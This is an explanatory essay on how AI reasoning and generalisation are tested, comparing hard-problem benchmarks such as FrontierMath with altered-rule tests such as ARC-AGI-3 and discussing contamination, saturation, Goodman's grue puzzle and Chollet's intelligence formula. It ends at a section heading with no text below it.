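# Whether generalisation means adapting to new rules or solving harder problems

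## How reasoning is tested and what is in dispute

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those in a system's training data. Any useful AI system does this to some degree, but people disagree about how different the new cases must be before success on them is strong evidence of reasoning. The disagreement has sharpened since 2024, as large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text and then practise reasoning at length) went from failing most olympiad problems to solving research-level mathematics. Some researchers take these results as the best evidence yet that machines can reason. Others reply that mathematics has fixed rules and an enormous written record, so developers can make a system skilled at it with enough training. They think a better test would change the rules and measure how well the system adapts.

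Researchers usually test generalisation by training a system on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. The test cases are unseen but come from the same source, so they are called in-distribution or in-domain. Out-of-distribution cases come from a different source or differ in some systematic way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates the distinction with a toy task in which a model learns to transform strings of letters such as A P P L. A test on the same string is in-distribution, while P A L P reorders the letters and A P P Y includes a letter that was not in the training string.

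Testing a system only on cases it has already seen can be very misleading. In *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn a task from a demonstration, the weaker agents succeeded 84.6% of the time after watching a video of the same case they were tested on. When the details of the case changed, their success rate fell to 46.2%, because they had mostly copied the actions in the video. The strongest agents stayed above 85% in both tests, so they had apparently learned the rule.

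A model that does well on one test unlike its training data may still do badly on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) gave open language models a little extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. One model scored 96.1% on the collection it had trained on, 86.0% on a second collection and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then subtracted the score predicted from in-domain performance and checked whether a better-than-expected result on one outside test went with a better-than-expected result on another. It did for some pairs of tests, but for others the relation was negative, and the same pair could give different results for different models. The models were small by 2026 standards and the study covered only one task, so the result may not apply to the systems in the news. It is still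 a reason for caution about treating "generalisation" as a single quantity.

### Competition-level benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Competition-level benchmarks draw on contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which strong secondary-school students sit, or use harder problems that experts write for the purpose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, works through a 2025 AIME problem in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. The task is to rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise about the origin and find the point below and to the right of the origin where the old and new curves meet.

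All the leading models of mid-2025 solved this reliably, and they did it the long way. They wrote down the equation of the rotated curve, substituted the original equation into it, and solved what came out:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

A quick contestant notices that the parabola is symmetric about the vertical axis, so rotating it by 60° gives the same curve as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The point must then lie on that line, so x² + √3x − 4 = 0 and x = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31. Either way, the solver applies the familiar rules of textbook coordinates and algebra to a new problem.

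FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI, sets much harder problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days. The mathematician Yang-Hui He, who helped to write Tier 4, the top level, says in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the main constraint was the form of the answer. However abstract the question, the answer had to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more, so that nobody would need to check a proof. One public sample problem combines infinite series, a condition on prime numbers and the rational points of an elliptic curve, and its answer is an integer of about 70 digits.

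For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 specialists, and screened out questions that the leading models of the day could already answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. Answering this takes far more knowledge than reasoning, although the exam also includes a lot of advanced mathematics.

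### What a score depends on

A model that has seen a question, or one very like it, in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination. Testers usually guard against it with a private test set, whose questions they withhold from developers. Epoch AI, for example, has published only two Tier 4 problems. When it tested the mathematics system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), its staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the questions nor the system's work during the test. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests on an Anthropic model because Anthropic's data-retention terms would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

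This defence is incomplete for FrontierMath, because OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20, which makes it possible to check for leakage. In March 2026, as Epoch AI reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. If leakage explained the Tier 4 scores, the model should have done clearly better on the visible problems, and there is no sign of that.

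Testers can also guard against memorised solutions by using problems that were still unsolved at a model's training cutoff. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all still open in August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned a solution. For later models, testers can drop any problems that people or machines had solved before the training cutoff and compare scores on the rest.

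Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model the task, keeps its memory and passes on its actions, so two scores on the same benchmark may measure different things. Epoch AI's standard harness for FrontierMath lets the model run Python code, forces an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (fragments of words) and cuts it off at one million. The AI co-mathematician ran on its own tools with no such limit. Being able to run code can matter a great deal. In another 2025 AIME problem, the task is to count the ordered triples of positive integers, none above 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it without running code when Epoch AI examined Grok 4, but it is easy with a Python script.

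### How fast the scores rose

In July 2025 the best model on FrontierMath Tier 4 was OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved three of 48 problems (6.3%), as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives xAI's Grok 4 a score of 2% that month, in a run that lost eight problems to connection errors. By October GPT-5 Pro held the record with 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, and the AI co-mathematician reached 48% in May. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6%, which would match 40 correct answers out of 41. By the end of that month another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked first with 100%, according to Epoch AI data reproduced in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

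The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Of the fifty problems in Tier 4, it corrected twelve and removed seven. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, relays Epoch AI's finding that scores rose for all models on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed much the same. So the errors lowered the early scores, but they cannot account for much of the later rise. Even if all three of o4-mini's correct answers were among the 31 unchanged problems, it solved only about 10% of those.

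On Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues reported 8.0% for OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% for that model in November 2026. The comparison overstates the newer model's advantage for two reasons. The exam's makers had screened the questions against the models of their day, which by design pushed the first scores towards zero. The 2026 figure is also "with tools", which generally means that the model can search the web and run code. In a web summary of Anthropic's tests, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them in April 2026. The testers blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up there. If tools typically add about eight points, most of the rise comes from the models themselves.

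When top scores are so high that a test no longer separates one system from another, the test has reached saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ on a test with n questions, and divide the gap by an estimate of its noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

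The saturation index is exp(−R²). It is near 1 when the scores of the five best models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are well spread. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 showed saturation, which was more common in older ones. Private test sets gave little protection against saturation, but only four benchmarks had one, too few for a firm conclusion.

OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated, but the five scores in its September table give an index of only about 0.18, which Akhtar and colleagues class as low. The test could still distinguish the newest model from its predecessors, but it could measure almost no improvement beyond a model that answered 40 of 41 questions correctly.

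### Tests that change the rules

A second family of tests keeps the problems fairly simple but changes what the solver may do, what follows from an action, or what counts as success. In FrozenLake, a toy game researchers use to test planning systems, a player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. A new map is just a new case under the old rules. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) changed the rules themselves, such as what an ice hole does or how a move carries the player, and tested these changes separately from new maps and new artwork. After extra training on a set of rule variants, its model predicted what would happen under four unseen rules with 94.2%, 99.0%, 76.1% and 59.2% accuracy, and it was clearly weak where the mechanics were entirely new. Other tests in this family replace mainstream programming languages with obscure ones, as *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) does, or withhold the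 rules, as in the games of ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Top scores on those games also rose from near zero to near perfect within 2026.

### Three separate claims

Arguments for this second family usually combine three claims, about meaning, measurement and evidence. A person can hold any one without the others, and the following sections test each.

The claim about meaning is that generalisation means adapting to new rules, so solving new problems under familiar rules does not count, however hard they are. This conflicts with ordinary usage in machine learning, where researchers also apply the word to unseen cases from the same source. Defenders of the claim have to show that the ordinary usage is too loose to be useful in discussing reasoning.

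Adaptability might be the better measure of progress whatever "generalisation" means. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) take this view in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of tests with hidden rules. They argue that most current evaluations measure how well a system applies learned skills to familiar problems, and that the gains on Humanity's Last Exam and at mathematical olympiads came from greater scale rather than new ways of reasoning. Someone who defines generalisation broadly could still prefer their measure, for instance because people will use AI where the rules change. If developers prove able to train for tests of adaptability as readily as for mathematics, even someone who accepts the narrow definition could reject the measure.

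The claim about evidence is that high scores on hard problems show little about whether a system generalises, particularly when the rules change. Experiments can bear on this claim most directly, because researchers can test the same systems on hard problems and on changed rules, then check whether the scores correlate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that it is not obvious that FrontierMath and similar sets test reasoning, however difficult their questions, since a correct final answer can come from memory or a shortcut. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their own exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show an ability to do research.

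Yang-Hui He draws a far bolder conclusion from the scores, that AI can fully automatically solve a generic, well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. Tier 4 cannot support that conclusion, because it consists of 41 private problems, all with answers that a program can mark. Epoch AI also gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra the 68 open Erdős problems, allowing $300 of computing for each and requiring proofs that a computer could check. The model solved only two, but nobody had solved either before, so it could not have remembered a solution.

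## What makes a rule new and a problem harder

A problem can be new to a solver in several ways, and people who disagree about generalisation often have different ones in mind. Sudoku illustrates them. In the ordinary game, the solver starts with a partly filled 9 by 9 grid and completes it so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution.

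| Kind of change | Example in Sudoku | What a solver who knows ordinary Sudoku must do |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Another 9 by 9 grid with different starting digits | Apply the same methods to other numbers |
| Larger instance | A 16 by 16 grid with 4 by 4 boxes and 16 symbols | Apply the same methods to many more cells |
| New surface form | Nine letters in place of the nine digits | Translate, then solve an ordinary puzzle |
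| Altered rule | Both main diagonals must also contain every digit once | Make deductions that use the extra constraint |
| Altered goal | The grid may have no solution, and the solver must say so | Show that no filling works |

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes changes like these to ten familiar games, producing more than 5,000 puzzles that were unlikely to be in models' training data. It classifies some of the changes differently, counting irregular boxes in Sudoku as a new form, alongside letters for digits. But a solver can turn the letters back into digits and have an ordinary puzzle, whereas irregular boxes change which cells have to differ from one another. Irregular boxes are therefore an altered rule, much like the diagonal constraint.

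Testers also choose how the solver finds out about a change. They can state the diagonal constraint in the instructions, or hide it and have a program accept or reject each entry. The solver then has to notice that a second 5 on a diagonal fails even when the row, column and box allow it. Testers can also introduce the constraint after thirty entries, with or without an announcement, so that a method that worked at first begins to fail. When the rule is hidden or changes without warning, the solver has to gather evidence about it while using it. Testers can hide the goal too, as in the ARC Prize games that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, where the player also has to work out what counts as winning.

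### Difficulty

Difficulty is how much search, knowledge or chained reasoning a problem takes while its rules stay fixed. One crude measure is the number of ways to fill in an answer before applying any rule. A 9 by 9 Sudoku with 50 empty cells has 9⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁸), and a 16 by 16 grid with 150 empty cells has 16¹⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁸¹). Good solvers never search all of these, so Liang and colleagues also ran an automated solver on many of their puzzles and counted how often it chose between branches and how often it backtracked.

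Those counts do not capture changes of surface form, such as replacing a grid's digits with letters, which can make a puzzle unfamiliar without making its logic any harder. The researchers measured such changes with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model.

Changing a rule usually changes the difficulty too, which makes a drop in scores hard to interpret. Most of the altered-rule games in *HardcoreLogic* required more work from the automated solver, but Minesweeper was an exception. Each number in Minesweeper is normally the count of mines in the neighbouring squares, but in the variant it is the count of clusters of touching mines. The variant also supplied more clues, so the solver needed fewer decisions than in the original game, yet language models scored lower. More search cannot explain that drop. The unfamiliar rule might, but so might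 the extra work of tracking which mines touch, which a count of decisions may not include.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran into the same problem when they asked models to add in number bases other than ten. They wanted tasks that were equally hard and differed only in familiarity, but base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They concluded that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

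### Cases near the border

A chess position that nobody has ever seen is a new instance, because the rules of chess cover it, but it can still be very unlike anything in a system's training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a small model on about 525 million positions after removing every position in which a player had more pieces of a kind than normal, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise in ordinary chess when a pawn promotes.

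On boards with extra pieces, the model still made a legal move 97.2% of the time. It chose the same move as Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, on 30% of these boards, compared with 56% of ordinary ones. Part of that fall probably comes from the measure, since a player with three queens often has several winning moves and the model may choose a different one from Stockfish. On puzzles with only one good move, agreement fell much less, from 70.5% to 67.7%. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, more than any real game could produce, the model still moved legally 90% of the time but matched Stockfish on only 2%. So a system can keep following the rules in a strange position while losing most of its skill at choosing good moves, even though the rules haven't changed.

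Chess with the knights and bishops swapped is harder to classify. Wu and colleagues made this swap in the starting position and asked models whether short openings were legal. A knight that starts on f1 can go to g3 on the first move but not to f3, the usual square. The rulebook fixes the starting position, so the swap formally changes a rule. But every piece moves as usual, and a player can work out the legal moves as in any unusual position.

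The same game can also be described in a way that makes the change sound much deeper. Every piece starts on its usual square, but the pieces called knights move like bishops and the pieces called bishops move like knights. Apart from the two swapped names, this is the same game as the one in which knights and bishops swap starting squares.

Horde, another variant that Mészáros and colleagues used, clearly alters the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Stockfish plays for checkmate and therefore cannot play Horde, so the researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports variants.

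An olympiad problem may need a new lemma, an intermediate result that the solver has to find and prove. In a classic puzzle of this style, the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. The solver needs to notice that every domino covers one black and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no covering exists. The rules of logic and domino placement stay the same, so the puzzle is a new instance, and it is hard because the solver has to find the idea.

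Supporters of hard problems can reasonably argue that finding an unfamiliar idea is as good a sign of generalisation as following an unfamiliar rule. The classification cannot settle this because it only describes what changed in the task. A task can keep its old rules and still have a solution unlike anything the solver has produced before.

### A new rule as a new instance

The main conceptual objection is that the line between rules and instances depends on what one counts as a rule. Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an answer, f_w(x), under a set of conditions w, which they call a world. A new instance changes x, and an altered rule changes w. If x is the sum 35 + 46, the answer is 81 when w is base ten and 82 when w is base nine.

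But one can just as well define a single function F(w, x) = f_w(x) that takes the base as an input. For a program that computes F, "base nine, 35 + 46" is one more instance. One can do the same with any rule that one can write down. A Sudoku program can take the box size as an input, and then the 16 by 16 grid involves no new rule. A general game-playing program can take the whole rulebook as an input, and then every game is an instance. Conversely, one could call every new Sudoku grid a new set of rules, because its starting digits constrain the solution just as the diagonals do.

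This seriously weakens the claim that generalisation simply means adapting to new rules. If the same change can be described as either a new rule or a new input, the distinction between rules and inputs cannot by itself decide what counts as generalisation. Supporters of that definition would need to say how much two tasks must differ, and in what respect.

The objection is much weaker against the practice of testing with altered rules. A function F can exist without a particular system having learned it. Someone who has only memorised sums in base ten has learned f for one value of w, and a question in base nine helps to show whether someone has learned more than that. A system that can take any rulebook as input and play well has the adaptability that such tests are meant to find. The objection also fits hidden rules poorly, because the solver has to infer w instead of receiving it as an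 input.

### New to whom

What a solver has seen before matters as much as the task. Wu and colleagues found that models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so text about them is common. Likewise, swapping north and south on a map usually lowered the models' performance less than other changes to the compass, perhaps because some plotting software already flips the vertical axis.

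Distance from the usual rule mattered in other tasks. When asked for finger positions on a retuned guitar, GPT-4 generally did worse the further the tuning was from the standard one, except that it did best on one popular alternative. "New" can therefore mean rare in training or far from the familiar case, and one rule can be rarer than another yet closer to the familiar case.

The same game can be new to a general model and familiar to a model trained on thousands of imitations, so a tester who wants to call a rule new needs to know how the system was prepared. Developers rarely publish their training data, however. ARC Prize responds by keeping its private games unlike the 25 public ones and excluding from its official leaderboard any system specially prepared for the benchmark. François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, accounts for prior experience in a formal measure of generalisation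 difficulty. *Witness* (2026), a study of puzzle games with hidden rules, compares benchmarks by what they keep out of training, which may be a rule or a whole game. This is more informative than "unseen", which could refer to either or just to a new level of a known game.

### Goodman's "grue"

Even someone who knew all of a system's training data would have to decide whether two rules are the same, and a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why this is not straightforward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that an object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first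 examined after t.

Suppose that in a game, a blue key opens a door up to move 50 and a red key opens it afterwards. Most people would say that the rule changed. Now let "bled" mean blue up to move 50 and red afterwards. In these terms the rule never changes, because the bled key always opens the door. A player who has seen only the first 50 moves has as much evidence that the blue key always opens the door as that the bled key does.

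The definition of "bled" mentions a time, but that doesn't show that the word is artificial. Goodman's argument, applied to the game, uses a second word, "rue", for red up to move 50 and blue afterwards. Anyone who starts with "bled" and "rue" has to define blue as "bled up to move 50 and rue afterwards", so for them the definition of blue mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning shows which one is natural.

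Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer words they have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution is inadequate too. But entrenchment can still help a tester if it describes what the solver is used to, even if it doesn't justify induction. What a solver is used to depends on a person's habits or a model's training, and experiments like those with number bases can help to identify it.

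Another good reply is to fix the vocabulary in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* does this by using only what it calls core knowledge, the basic notions people have from early life. Its games involve objects, simple geometry, intuitive physics and things that pursue goals, and avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols. In that vocabulary, the rule has changed if a door stops opening to the blue key. This leaves Goodman's puzzle unsolved, but people who share the vocabulary can agree on what counts as a change. Whether a machine shares it has to be tested separately. No rule in such a game is entirely new, either, since a player who could carry over nothing would have no reason to prefer one guess to another.

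### Comparing the programs that solve two games

If newness is a matter of degree, it would help to measure it. *ARC-AGI-3* compares pairs of games by the length of the programs written to solve them. If a single program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs joined together, the games are probably too alike.

Suppose one solver has 600 lines and the other has 400, for a total of 1,000. If a single program could solve both games in 450 lines, it would be 55% shorter, and the designers would reject the pair. If the program needed 700 lines, it would be only 30% shorter, and the pair would pass.

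In symbols, if the separate solvers have lengths a and b and the joint solver has length c, the designers reject the pair when

c ≤ (a + b) / 2.

This standard is lenient. If two games have solvers of 1,000 lines each, with 900 lines in common, a joint program needs the 900 common lines plus 100 more for each game, or 1,100 in total. That is 45% shorter than the 2,000 lines of the two separate solvers, so the games pass even though their solvers share 90% of their lines.

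A more basic limit is that a program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solver for either. If the separate solvers are as short as possible, c is at least the greater of a and b, and the test can reject a pair only when all three lengths are equal. In the 450-line example, the joint program shows that the 600-line solver was needlessly long. The test can catch near-duplicates, particularly when the separate solvers are longer than they need to be, but passing it is weak evidence that two games are very different.

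The result also depends on the programming language, which brings back Goodman's problem in a milder form. Maze solvers, for example, are shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding paths. The shortest programs for a task in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. That amount hardly matters for long programs, but for a small game it may exceed the difference being measured.

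Besides applying this test, the designers avoid games that merely enlarge one mechanic, and they want later levels to become difficult by combining ideas from earlier ones. So they aim to make each game different from the others and to have it get harder as it goes on.

### Distance between hidden rules

Another approach measures how much learning one rule helps a player learn another. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) introduced a setting in which researchers control every feature of the rule. Nine pieces of various colours and shapes lie on a 6 by 6 board with a bucket at each corner. The player has to clear the board by moving pieces into buckets, and learns only whether the game accepts each move. One rule sends each colour to its own bucket. Another makes the player take pieces in reading order, from left to right and top to bottom. A compound rule requires reading order and sends each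 piece to its nearest bucket.

Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, offered three conjectures about a "space" of such rules:

- Rules that differ greatly in concept or complexity will not be near each other on any reasonable measure.
- If two rules are components of a third, learning both of them makes the third easier to discover.
- More complex rules are always harder to learn.

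They say that rule A "prepares" a learner for rule B if learning A first makes B easier to learn. A may prepare a learner for B better than B does for A, so the distance from A to B could differ from the distance from B to A. Preparation can also be negative, when learning A first makes B harder to learn.

Their own results count against the third conjecture, because they show that adding conditions to a rule does not necessarily make it harder to discover. Agents found it easier to learn a rule that fixed both the order of the colours and the bucket for each colour than a rule that fixed only the order.

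In a follow-up, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, put a number on preparation. They counted the moves an agent made before it began a run of ten correct ones, and took the median M over repeated runs. The transfer ratio is then

T = M (after learning another rule first) / M (starting from scratch).

A ratio below 1 means that the earlier rule helped, and a ratio above 1 means that it hindered.

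The two compound rules they examined supported the second conjecture. Agents that had separately learned reading order and the nearest-bucket rule had a ratio of about 0.2 on the compound of the two, meaning they learned it roughly five times as fast. For a compound of colour matching and filling the buckets clockwise, the ratio was about 0.5. Learning only the clockwise part first slowed agents down, with a ratio above 1.7, and learning some unrelated rules first raised the ratio above 3.

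These figures come from agents that received the board as a list of pieces, each with its colour, shape and position. Other agents received the same information as a set of maps, one for each colour and shape, and learning the components of the reading-order compound helped them only a little. The researchers also grouped rules by their effect on later learning, once for each encoding. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, scoring −0.035 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. Which rules were close to each other depended almost entirely on how the agent received the board, much as one would expect from Goodman's puzzle.

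The agents were small networks that learned each rule over thousands of moves, so we can't assume that any of these distances hold for large language models. Mathew and colleagues call the work exploratory because they made hundreds of comparisons from few runs. They also had to fill gaps in the data with averages before grouping the rules. Still, the transfer ratio has an advantage over comparing programs because it measures how new a rule is to a particular learner with a particular history. Applying it to a leading model would require training that model repeatedly with and without the earlier rule, which few people outside the companies that build such models could do.

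## The argument for measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A measure of how new a task is to a learner can also help to judge the learner. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, built a definition of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC test. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge and its experience. The case for testing AI with changed rules rests largely on this paper. Applied to hard problems, the argument runs as follows:

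1. Developers can buy skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.
2. So skill alone does not show general ability.
3. Hard problems in a familiar domain are still a fixed task.
4. Nobody can prepare a system for tasks that nobody foresaw.
5. So researchers should measure progress by how efficiently a system learns such tasks.

Chollet's examples of skill gained through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data were mostly games, and premise 3 extends his reasoning to fields such as mathematics. Premise 4 is nearly true by definition, but it is hard to apply because testers must find tasks that developers did not foresee. Developers may also be able to train systems to be adaptable in general.

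### How developers buy skill

Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play. A programmer can store the best move for each one, and the resulting program never loses, although it only looks up answers. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this, but a system can practise them for as long as its developers can pay for computing. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the systems that mastered Atari games, Go and StarCraft trained over millions or billions of steps in environments that stayed the same. ARC Prize describes such extensive training as "buying" skill, and argues that it hides how well the system generalises.

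Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make a similar point about chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult, but such a program can do nothing else.

Premise 1 is too strong if it covers every fixed task. It is safest as a claim about tasks for which data or practice is easy to get, because developers need either plenty of examples or some way for the system to practise and have its attempts marked. Mathematics offers both, since computers can check final answers and formal proofs. Developers have neither for a task such as negotiating a peace treaty, where there are few records and feedback is slow.

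The step to premise 2 also needs care, because developers who could have trained a system for a particular skill may not have done so. Suppose that 90% of systems with broad ability would pass some mathematics test, and that 80% of narrow systems would pass it after heavy training. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system has broad ability by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If only 5% of narrow systems could pass without that training, a pass by a system that hadn't received it would multiply the odds by 18. The numbers are invented, but they show how premise 2 can be true while a test score is still useful evidence of broad ability, provided we know how the system was prepared.

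One objection is that a single model may now be skilled at thousands of tasks, and it is implausible that it was trained for each one separately. Such breadth is better evidence of generalisation than one high score. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the number of possible skills has no limit, so no checklist can be complete, and that testers should measure how fast a system learns new skills. That is a good reason to measure speed of learning as well, but it does not explain how one model came to have so many skills.

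### Grades of generalisation

Chollet graded generalisation by how much new cases differ from those a system has already encountered. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, as an image classifier does when it recognises cats in unseen photographs. The system needs a dense set of examples from the same source, so this is roughly what machine-learning researchers call in-distribution generalisation.

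Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the designers did not foresee. One test of it, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, is to send a machine into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019 Chollet's only examples of systems capable of it were people and possibly some other animals.

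A case can be new to a system even though its developers prepared for it. Tax software that has never processed a particular divorced couple's return still handles it correctly if a programmer wrote a rule for divorced couples. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, where the situation only has to be new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it must also be new to the developers.

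Private test sets do not guarantee that a benchmark measures developer-aware generalisation. Epoch AI can withhold a FrontierMath problem from every developer, but developers still know that it will be a research-level problem with a single exact answer, and they can train a model on thousands of problems of that kind. Supporters of hard problems can reply that developers foresee only part of the task, because they cannot foresee the particular idea that a hard problem will need.

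### The formula

Chollet turned these ideas into a formula about the lengths of programs. Let S₀ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases, and let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | S₀) is the length of the shortest program that turns S₀ into S. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the test solution that a programmer could not get from the training solution:

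GD = H(S | S₀) / H(S).

The measure is 0 if the training solution already works in the test, and close to 1 if the training solution is no help. Chollet also takes account of the system's initial state, M₀, so that anything the developers built in doesn't count as new. The numerator of this developer-aware version is H(S | S₀, M₀).

Prior knowledge P and experience E are also shares of the solution S:

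P = [H(S) − H(S | M₀)] / H(S)

E = Σₜ [H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, dₜ)] / H(S).

P is the share of the solution that the system holds before training begins. At step t, the system is in state Mₜ and receives data dₜ. E adds up how much of the solution each batch of data supplies beyond what the system already holds at that step. Knowledge and data unrelated to the task add nothing to P or E, because they do not bring the system any closer to S.

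The intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks is then

I = average over tasks T of [ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E)].

- θ_T is the level of skill that the system has to reach on task T.
- ω_T is a weight for how much the tester values the task.
- C is a curriculum, a course of training after which the system reaches that level, and p_C is the probability of that curriculum.

Put simply, the formula weights the skill gained by how much generalisation the task required, then divides the result by the prior knowledge and experience used to gain that skill.

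### A larger puzzle and an altered one

Suppose a system trains on ordinary 9 by 9 Sudoku. It also receives a leaflet describing three variants that never appear in the training puzzles. One has a 16 by 16 grid, and another requires both main diagonals to contain every digit. In the third, arrows cross the grid, and the digits along each arrow must add up to the digit in a circle at its end. If the shortest solver for ordinary Sudoku takes 1,000 bits, the figures might look like this:

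| Test puzzle | Bits to add to the ordinary solver | Length of the new solver | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 grid | 20 | 1,020 | 0.02 |
| Diagonals | 60 | 1,060 | 0.06 |
| Arrows | 400 | 1,400 | 0.29 |

The larger puzzle can be far harder to solve by search because it has many more possible fillings. But the solver needs only a new grid size and some extra symbols, and generalisation difficulty depends on the length of the program, regardless of how long it takes to run. A much harder puzzle can therefore need almost no generalisation.

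The diagonal rule scores low too, because a program that already checks rows and columns needs little more to check two diagonals. So the formula gives high scores only to changes that require a substantially different solver, whether or not they alter the rules. This partly answers the objection that any new rule can be redescribed as a new input, since the formula measures how much the solution changes, however one describes the change in the task.

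Suppose two systems both learn to solve the arrow puzzles. Each starts with knowledge worth 350 of the 1,400 bits, so P = 0.25. This knowledge includes what a grid is, but nothing about arrows. One system learns the remaining 1,050 bits the first time it sees them, so E = 0.75. With the weight and the skill level both set to 1, it scores 0.29/1 = 0.29. The other system forgets so much that it needs the same information four times, so its E is 3 and it scores 0.29/3.25, or about 0.09. A third system that starts with a complete arrow solver scores 0, because nothing in the solution is new to it.

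Ordinary puzzles contain no information about arrows, so without the leaflet a system could get the missing 400 bits only from built-in knowledge or a lucky guess. A tester who wants to measure learning therefore has to provide material the system can learn from.

Because Chollet's formula ignores running time, it implies that hardly any theorem calls for generalisation. A short program can list every possible formal proof in order of length and check each one, and given unlimited time it would prove every provable theorem, though it would take far too long to be useful on an olympiad problem. Chollet noted that one could also measure efficiency in computing time or energy, but he left both out of the formula. A critic can fairly object that premise 3 depends largely on this omission.

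### Testing how a system models a new game

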